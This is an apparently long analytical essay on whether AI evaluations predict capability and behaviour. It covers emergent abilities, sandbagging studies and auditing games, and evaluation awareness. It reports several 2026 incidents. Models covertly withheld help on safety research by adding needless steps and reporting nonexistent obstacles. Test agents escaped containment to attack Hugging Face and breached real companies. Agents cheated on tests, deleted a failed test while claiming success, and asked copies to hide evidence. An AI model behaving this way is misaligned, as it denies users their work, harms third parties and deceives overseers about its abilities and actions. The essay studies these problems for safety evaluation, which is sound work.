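On ten-step tasks, a model could improve steadily from 50% to 70% accuracy per step and seem to have learned nothing, then go from 80% to 99% and seem to have acquired a new ability. A small test makes the scores more misleading. A model that gets half the steps right will complete about one task in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

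When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they used larger tests, they found that the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

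This explains many jumps well, but it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. An attack on a computer network that needs ten steps also fails if any one of them fails. If a model's success rate per step, p, rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in nine to more than half. This is a reason to measure p. AISI does something similar on The Last Ones by recording how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so it can see progress before any model finishes. That works only if evaluators know the steps, and a model that found a shorter route to the same result could skip most of them.

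Researchers have since tried to use smooth improvement to forecast when abilities will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models further training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They could in some cases predict whether a model built with up to four times as much computing would have the ability, based on how the point at which it appeared shifted with the amount of further training. However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

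Similarly, in unpublished work that AISI describes, newer models do better on average but worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Someone who extends the average trend may therefore forecast the next model's overall score quite well but still be wrong about the particular ability that would make it dangerous.

### What evaluators can rule out

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks. Below that budget, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how runs ended, which helps to distinguish these failures from ones that more tokens would not fix. On HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics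 problems, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs stopped because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, more than a third ran out of tokens.

Testing at very large budgets is expensive, so AISI is developing ways to forecast the results from cheaper runs. In its cyber tests, increasing the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the time horizon about sevenfold, or a little over 50% for each doubling. Nobody knows how far that rate continues, and a forecaster who guessed wrong could be off by a large factor.

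Evaluators can often set only a conditional limit on what a strong model can do. For example, they may find that with certain tools and a budget below a certain amount, the model almost never completes a particular kind of attack. That limit may not hold for an attacker who can spend 100 times as much.

Such a ceiling is also temporary, because the price of tokens falls and an attack that costs too much this year may be affordable next year. The retesting that Redwood Research suggests therefore has to include old models as well as new ones.

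Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that nobody has a general way to tell when elicitation is complete, and the rising cyber curves are good evidence of this. But when scores stay flat across budgets, harnesses and ways of dividing up the attempts, a developer has much better grounds for claiming the system can't do a task than a single failed test could give.

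## Can a system hide its strength on purpose?

A score that stays flat across token budgets and harnesses is evidence of a limit only if the model was trying to succeed. A model that was failing on purpose would get the same flat score, even with more tokens and better tools.

Sandbagging differs from an ordinary elicitation gap. Evaluators can narrow an ordinary gap by working harder, and there is no particular reason to expect a missing tool to lower scores most on the most dangerous tasks. A sandbagging model could do well on every harmless task and deliberately fail only the tests that decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. The size of the error then depends on what the model chooses to do, so uncertainty about its capability is partly uncertainty about its actions.

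Even a modest suspicion of sandbagging makes a failed test much less reassuring. In the earlier example, with even odds beforehand and elicitation that worked 99 times in 100, a failed test left a 1% chance that the model had the ability. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it successfully. A capable model would then fail the test with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109, and the chance that a model has the ability after failing is

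(0.5 × 0.109) / (0.5 × 0.109 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.098,

or about 10%. Better prompts and larger budgets can hardly reduce that figure, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about whether the model tried.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, distinguish two sources of sandbagging. In developer-induced sandbagging, people instruct or train a model to do badly. Researchers do this to study the problem, but a dishonest developer could do it to get a model past a regulator. In model-initiated sandbagging, the underperformance comes from behavior or goals the model has learned. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers a model that lowers its scores to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

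### Underperformance on request

The early experiments all studied developer-induced underperformance. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading language models could underperform selectively when told to. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked models," which do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a particular password. Researchers can measure such a model's full ability by entering the password, then test how much of that ability another method recovers without it. Further training on a few good demonstrations usually recovered most of the hidden ability.

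In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden ability. They used password-locked models and a new kind they designed to be harder to unlock. Better prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the new models.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a high score can lead a model to underperform on purpose, even without explicit instructions or special training. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that having to write code that runs makes it harder for models to act on that intention.

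*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests language models with a method that clinical psychologists have long used to catch people who fake memory loss or other impairments. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so a person who does that badly almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in the study tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A respondent who always picks the second option will score about 25 whether or not they know the answers.

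### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of whether evaluators can catch a sandbagging model. Most of the researchers worked at AISI, and the others were from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked. Without knowing how they had been made, a blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking and noughts and crosses.

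The red team called the sandbagging models Cedar and Oak. Cedar held back on most of the tests, answering much like a smaller model, and Oak held back only on hacking. Two of the three honest models, Baobab and Maple, had odd but harmless habits. The third, Yew, was a small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

To win, the blue team had to give both sandbaggers an overall probability of at least 90% and each honest model no more than 50%. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could study the models but not train them, and another 80 for a second phase, in which it could. Its overall probabilities of sandbagging were as follows:

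| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, when tossing a coin would have got two or three. At the end of the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. (The figures of 49% and the many just above 90% probably owe something to the scoring rules, and Taylor and colleagues suspect as much.)

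Behavioural tests did worst. The blue team read transcripts, had AI agents read many more, and tried sixteen sets of instructions to see whether any raised a model's score. The instructions helped some honest models more than they helped Cedar, and even irrelevant ones such as Bible verses sometimes worked. The team never found a principled way to tell which improvements were suspicious. An AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts treated the model's score of 49.9% as a possible sign that it was aiming for exactly 50%. The team suspected Yew of hiding its strength because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

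The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. These probes had been trained to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character. They gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, and later analysis showed that the scores fell when the researchers supplied its password. The blue team's first guesses would have been somewhat better if it had relied on the probes. But the probes also reacted to some of the harmless habits and couldn't detect Oak's sandbagging, and the team had no good way of knowing when to trust them.

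In an easier trial game, the models sometimes made obviously intentional errors. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. So evaluators can catch crude sandbagging by reading a model's answers, but they can't rely on that when somebody has trained the model to underperform convincingly.

### Why one example was enough

In the second phase, the blue team took one problem that a model had struggled with, had a stronger model solve it, and trained the first model on the solution. This restored Cedar's full performance on every test where the researchers tried it. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by 35 percentage points.

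Cedar already had the knowledge, since a single worked example can't teach a model graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. The training only had to stop it from answering like the smaller model. The improvement also spread between subjects. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its noughts and crosses score by 41. Oak, which held back only on hacking, didn't improve at hacking after training on other subjects. An evaluator who doesn't know where a model is holding back therefore has to train it on every kind of task that matters.

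The method also raised the scores of honest models, because they weren't performing at their best either. One example raised Baobab's science score by 10 points and the honest reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by the same amount. In noughts and crosses, the computer opponent always replied in the same way, so the models could learn the winning moves from the example and copy them. Even Oak's gain of 35 points is a misleading measure of sandbagging, since supplying its password raised its score by only 13.

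A large improvement after training can mean that the model was hiding its ability, that earlier elicitation was poor, or that the model has just learned something new. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because the higher score is the relevant one in each case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it. But AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

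Niyigaba and colleagues tried to recover hidden ability by switching off some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They measured which heads tended to be active together. In all four models they tested, groups of heads that normally worked together became less closely connected when the researchers prompted the model to answer wrongly. Switching off the heads whose connections had weakened most recovered some of the lost performance, and reduced performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. However, the researchers found those heads by comparing the model's activity when it was told to answer honestly and when it was told to sandbag. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging on its own initiative can't make the same comparison, because they don't know which of its answers are honest.

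### What models have done without being told

OpenAI has evidence of both kinds of sandbagging for GPT-6 Astra, which are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. These monitors read the model's written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include anything incriminating. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the card's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." This finding shows what Astra can do when instructed, but not whether it would sandbag on its own.

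On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra did underperform without being told to, though on research work and possibly for a different reason. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August. Researchers who used Astra for safety work complained that it added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

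OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other, while Sol scored almost the same on both. The gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI left out open refusals, and 4.7 when it also left out runs in which Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI removed every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

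The problem also appeared in everyday use by OpenAI's staff. Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability research requests. Most of the gap in the experiment came from runs with no such explicit decision, so the true rates of withholding help could be higher.

Researchers disagreed about how sinister this was. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI. Williams thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra finds the tasks suspect but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. These views are compatible, since a model can have an innocent reason for stopping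 work and still mislead people by hiding that it has stopped.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release, or obstructing safety research as part of a strategy. It couldn't rule out motives that Astra hadn't written down. But overcaution would also distort a capability test. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge involve work that a cautious model might well find suspect, and if the model does less than it could without saying so, evaluators will underestimate it. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, but that wouldn't fix this error because the model wouldn't have refused.

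The case also blurs the line between developer-induced and model-initiated sandbagging. Nobody at OpenAI asked for this behaviour, but the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In some tests, one of the automated graders used to set those rewards had given higher scores to covert underperformance than to either open refusal or finished work. OpenAI hasn't established that the grader caused the problem. Taylor and colleagues had warned that training could produce sandbagging by accident, for example if developers trained a model not to refuse and it learned to underperform in less visible ways instead.

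### How much does training guarantee?

The auditing game supports Redwood Research's view that a little fine-tuning should stop a model from holding back, at least for password-locked models and tasks with clear answers. Taylor and colleagues caution that these models may be easier to unlock than real sandbaggers. The red team had trained them directly to underperform, so the models had no aims of their own to protect. A model that had to work out when to underperform might resist training more cleverly, though it might also reveal its plans in its written reasoning.

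A more basic objection is that the trainers need either a good answer to show the model or a reliable way to mark its answers. They have both for a hacking challenge, but may have neither for judging research ideas or planning a long project, especially if the model is better at the task than they are. They could train it on tasks they can check and hope that it also stops holding back on the others, but Oak's behaviour shows that this can fail.

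Marking the model's own answers has a further weakness, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model does. If a model gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts will contain no good answers. A model could also consistently avoid the behaviour that would earn a reward so that training doesn't change it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Or it might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and hold back elsewhere.

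Ryd and colleagues tested how well training works when the trainers are weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, a red team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers on request, in up to 90% of cases. A blue team then tried to recover the model's ability in olympiad mathematics, science and programming. The blue team had help from either a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, or a very weak one, Llama 3.1-8B, along with ten verified answers.

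| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak model's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak model's answers, in mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Imitating a weaker model's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. When a weaker model graded its answers, the sandbagger learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing. When only the ten verified answers were available, it rarely tried a correct answer. Imitation first broke the model's habit of giving bad answers, so reinforcement learning then had some good answers to reward. The combination worked even with the very weak model, because the sandbagger already had the skill and didn't need to learn it from its trainer.

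This is a substantial reply to the objection, because the red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it. Trainers evidently don't have to match a model's ability to bring most of it out. But Ryd and colleagues could calculate the share of ability recovered only because their problems had known answers and they knew how well the model did when it wasn't sandbagging. On a task where nobody can grade the result, the same training might recover 99% of a model's ability or 40%, and its developer couldn't tell which.

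The same doubt applies to the AI evaluations that models designed for METR. Its staff found these evaluations useless, though they may well have been the best the models could do. But designing evaluations is close to the safety research on which Astra quietly did less than it could, so a poor result from a model like Astra could also mean that it held back.

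## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

Astra did less work on tasks that looked like safety research than on the same tasks under other names. If names and comments can change how much of a job a model does, the many small differences between a safety test and real work might also change whether it obeys a rule. Models often notice those differences and recognise that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, but OpenAI's own comparison found a gap in the other direction.

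### Worse in the test than at work

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved on real jobs. In the test, an agent comes across a warning during a long task and has to decide whether to respect it. For the real jobs, the researchers found comparable moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

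Depending on the model, the written reasoning included a mention of being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. But recognising the test doesn't seem to explain the models' lower scores. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. When they also described what the evaluation was measuring, its performance changed substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

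The models' mistake was understandable. Many safety tests check whether an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. A warning that appears mid-task can look like one of these instructions, so an agent may deliberately ignore it. According to Infobae, 46.1% of all attempts succeeded, but the rate was 61.3% when the model worked out the test's real objective and 22.8% when it thought the test was about prompt injection.

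If we simplify by assuming that every attempt fell into one of those two groups, the model must have guessed right in about 60% of them, since 0.605 × 61.3 + 0.395 × 22.8 is 46.1. If a later model guessed right 90% of the time and was otherwise identical, its score would rise to about 57%. That 11-point gain on a safety test might not carry over to real use at all, because models think about tests much less often there.

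Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. If the warnings in real coding sessions were easier to respect, there would be a gap between behaviour in tests and in use even if no model ever noticed a test. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with stated objectives, which compares results within the same test. The evidence that a model's beliefs about the objective affect its behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that they explain the whole gap.

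### Better when told about the test

Eight days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a small experiment with the result that people had been worried about, in which an Anthropic model cheated less when told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

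This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it agrees with earlier findings. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that models covertly misbehaved more often when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and less often when researchers added it.

Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's models both seem to have done what they thought the testers were looking for, which would reconcile their apparently conflicting results. The sentence that peralice added announced a test and stated that it measured behaviour, which nearly gives away the objective in an environment with an obvious way to cheat. The bare announcement in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment contained no such hint and had no significant effect. Fable 5.2 could easily tell what the testers were looking for,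 so it looked better than it would have without the hint. OpenAI's models often guessed wrong, so they looked worse than they were in real use.

OpenAI had described this kind of reasoning in March 2026, in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move because of something the player knows but the character doesn't. A model is metagaming when it reasons about who might be grading or monitoring it, although the scenario mentions neither. Its conclusions can be wrong. In one of their examples, a model correctly recognises a test of alignment but concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

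They also found that during training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. As metagaming increased, the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose in many of the test environments. This is another reason to doubt that awareness changes behaviour in any one direction.

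### What a forecaster can still use

The gap between tests and use varies by model, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding the same number of points to every test score. With gaps from 10.2 to 37.4 points, a model that respects warnings in 50% of test cases might respect them in anywhere from 60% to 87% of real ones. If a model behaves like Fable 5.2, the forecaster would have to subtract points instead.

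Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that models which did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model, even though it gave the wrong rate for both.

That might not be true of models that differ in how well they recognise a test. On a set of trap environments that peralice's group is building, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, while Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated about 30% of the time. Fable 5.2 looked so honest that peralice at first suspected grading mistakes, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which peralice used as a comparison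 without a trap. peralice now thinks that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, the traps greatly exaggerated the difference between the two models.

To correct for evaluation awareness, a developer has to know how common it is, and how much and in which direction it changes behaviour. Anthropic has published more about how common it is. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how much the model's belief that it was being tested had shaped its actions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score that high means that the awareness affected a particular choice. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card contains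 almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse. If they all became better, the audit was far too optimistic, but if the model often misread the test, the audit might even have been too harsh.

The 43% figure may be too low. Kumari reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. A model's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, OpenAI found metagaming in 54.9% of samples near the end of capability training and in 2.7% by release. Over the same period, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The later training may have made o3 behave well for good reasons or taught it to stop writing about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.

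OpenAI's answer in December was to use three kinds of measurement together:

- Fixed tests present each new model with the same tasks, so researchers can compare models and notice when an old fault returns. They are also the easiest to recognise as tests, and an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.
- Researchers can watch what models do in training and in real work. This largely avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the monitors may miss things, the jobs change from month to month, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff don't use models the way its customers do, either.
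- Auditor agents, which are AI systems with a large computing budget, can search for ways to make a model misbehave and change the task after each attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user.

OpenAI replayed old conversations with a new model partly to make testing before release as realistic as actual use. But OpenAI now says that its simulations of agents' work have the same problem as fixed tests, because a model may notice a simulated tool giving inconsistent answers and realise it is being tested.

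Outsiders can sometimes watch real use too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about the same share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. Outsiders can measure rates like these without forecasting from artificial tests, but only for models that people are already using.

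### The attack on Hugging Face

Rates are useful only for behaviour that somebody has thought to count. In several incidents in 2026, developers knew their models were good at hacking but didn't foresee how the models would use that skill.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had already rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity, and the testers relied on isolation to keep the agents working on the exercises. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that the models had turned an internal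 software repository into a message board, where they shared the methods that led to the attack.

The 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, so their decisions weren't independent, and the whole episode may be closer to a single observation than to 1,200. So even though 700 of them did this, we can't conclude that an agent has a 58% chance of doing it.

*When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026), an article on a programming blog, says that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. But METR, which investigated the agents' reasoning, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. METR's account is better supported, but in both accounts the agents were preoccupied with how they would be scored.

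### Real targets in simulated exercises

Anthropic's models got into real systems for a more ordinary reason. Anthropic had given them hacking exercises against invented companies and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. The models were supposed to attack only the invented targets. Their ability to hack was no surprise, since the exercises were there to measure it.

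The models' behaviour varied a good deal when they met a real system. According to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, an invented company in four of the runs had the same name as a real internet domain, and Claude broke into the real company's systems. It recognised that they were real and carried on, and in two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems then downloaded and ran. A third model, which Anthropic hadn't released, got into an application, worked out that it was real and stopped. Google later said that its Gemini model had reached three real companies in May and stopped each time.

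All these models were capable of breaking in, so capability doesn't explain why some stopped and others didn't. In its recorded reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software wouldn't be acceptable if the internet was real, then decided that it was in a simulation. In this case, believing that it was in a test made the model behave worse, the opposite of what happened with Fable 5.2. The testers had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, but a model can also reach that conclusion by itself. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, one model mentioned being under evaluation in almost a quarter of the real cases.

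### Astra and the targets outside its task

TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a version of the model before its release, in a simulation and with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. By then OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so its ability to carry out such an attack was on record, but the rating did not establish whether it would do so without being asked.

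This was the opposite of what happened in OpenAI's own simulations, where Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never did. Someone who had seen only those results would have expected Astra to stay within its task more often than Sol.

Part of the difference may come from capability, because AISI's figures count only attacks that the model completed. If both models had started such an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, AISI would have reported about the same figures. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% therefore doesn't prove that Astra was more willing to go outside its task. The rate of completed attacks is still the one that matters to the targets' owners.

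### A new act or a familiar kind of act?

Believers in Vingean uncertainty can cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The testers knew that the agents were strong, but they could not have predicted the actions that took hundreds of agents from a set of exercises to another company's servers. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* says that Sol found and used a previously unknown security flaw along the way.

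Others see the same events as the latest examples of behaviour researchers had been recording for more than a year. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) traces them to an experiment by the research group Palisade, which told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. In Ward's view, the models pursued their assigned goal by a route nobody had meant to leave open, so nothing malfunctioned.

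A more recent warning came about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when METR found Sol cheating on its tests. The model extracted hidden answers, and in one case it tried to get other copies of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It cheated so much that METR couldn't settle on a measure of its capability. Its 50% time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

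Someone who had read METR's results in June could reasonably have predicted that Sol would look for ways around a hard hacking test. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or that the victim would be a company with no part in the test. The chess results did not show how much damage a later act of the same kind might do.

The familiar pattern is also easier to see afterwards. "Exceeding its scope" covers so many possible acts that a forecaster who predicts only that a model will sometimes do it is unlikely to be wrong. Engadget describes another of OpenAI's cases, in which an agent had to list large lakes and give a web page as its source. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it posted its answer online and cited that. Hardly anyone would have thought of this beforehand, though once described it is obviously a way of satisfying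 the checker without doing what the checker was for.

For many safeguards, however, it is enough to know what kind of act to expect. A tester who expects agents to look for ways around an exercise has a reason to cut off their internet access, whichever flaw they might use. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers did not know that their own machines were connected to the internet, and checking would have taken no superhuman insight, so those cases are weak evidence for Vingean uncertainty. The attack on Hugging Face is a better example, because the agents overcame a barrier that was supposed to hold.

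The testers at OpenAI also couldn't have forecast the result from the agents' aim, since they seem to have been wrong about that too. If the agents aimed to solve the exercises, the testers could expect them to work on those. If the agents aimed to get a good score, or information about the scoring, by any means they could find, greater capability made an attack on the test's surroundings more likely. METR's results in June were evidence about this aim, but they couldn't have shown which target the agents would attack.

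An experiment at Anthropic suggests where such an aim might come from. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many such tasks are badly designed or impossible, so a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks and chose to hack when they put it in a replica of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do the things it had refused when they told it that someone would grade its answer and placed a grader where the model could see it.

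An evaluator who tested Hacker Opus only on ordinary requests would have approved it, and one who tested it only on graded tasks would have thought it dangerous everywhere. Both would have measured its behaviour accurately in the conditions they chose. The researchers built their replica after the attack, so they knew which conditions to copy, and they deliberately chose bad training tasks. Even so, forecasters can learn from the experiment to check whether a model's training rewarded cheating and whether the new situation resembles that training.

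There is some evidence that tests predict behaviour better when developers base them on real failures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model for long-running tasks had misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. The company paused that use, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real work. Tests built this way cover only what has already gone wrong, so OpenAI needs its auditor agents to find failures that haven't happened yet.

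## How the two uncertainties combine in a risk estimate

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to combine what it knows about the model's strength with what it knows about the model's behaviour. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that safety standards define risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. One way to estimate the probability is to list the levels of capability c that a system might have and the actions a that it might take, and add up every combination:

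risk = sum over all c and a of P(c) × P(a given c) × P(harm given a and c)

P(c), the chance that the system has capability c, represents uncertainty about capability. P(a given c), the chance that a system with that capability takes action a, represents uncertainty about action. The developer multiplies these two probabilities by the chance that the action does harm. If some harms are worse than others, the developer can also multiply each result by the severity of the harm.

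In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is strong at hacking and a 70% chance that it is weak. The only dangerous thing the model might do is attack a system outside its task.

| | If weak | If strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is like this | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that it attacks | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that an attack does harm | 1% | 50% |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.014% | 1.5% |

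The total risk is about 1.5%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is strong. A developer who averaged each row first would get a 4.4% chance of an attack and a 15.7% chance that an attack does harm. Multiplying those averages gives 0.7%, less than half the correct total, because this ignores that the model most likely to attack is also most likely to succeed.

When one factor is very small, the developer doesn't need to know much about the others. If an attack did harm only once in a million attempts, it would hardly matter whether the model attacked in 2% of cases or 10%. METR (2026) used similar reasoning when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It concentrated on capability because it thought current models' limited capability did more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to become more important as models improve.

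### What a perfect capability test leaves

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has none. If A is the system's action and C its capability, then

H(A) = I(A;C) + H(A given C)

The total uncertainty about the action is the part that comes from not knowing the system's capability, I(A;C), plus the part that remains once capability is known. On average, a perfect capability test removes all of the first part and an imperfect test removes less, but no capability test can remove the second part.

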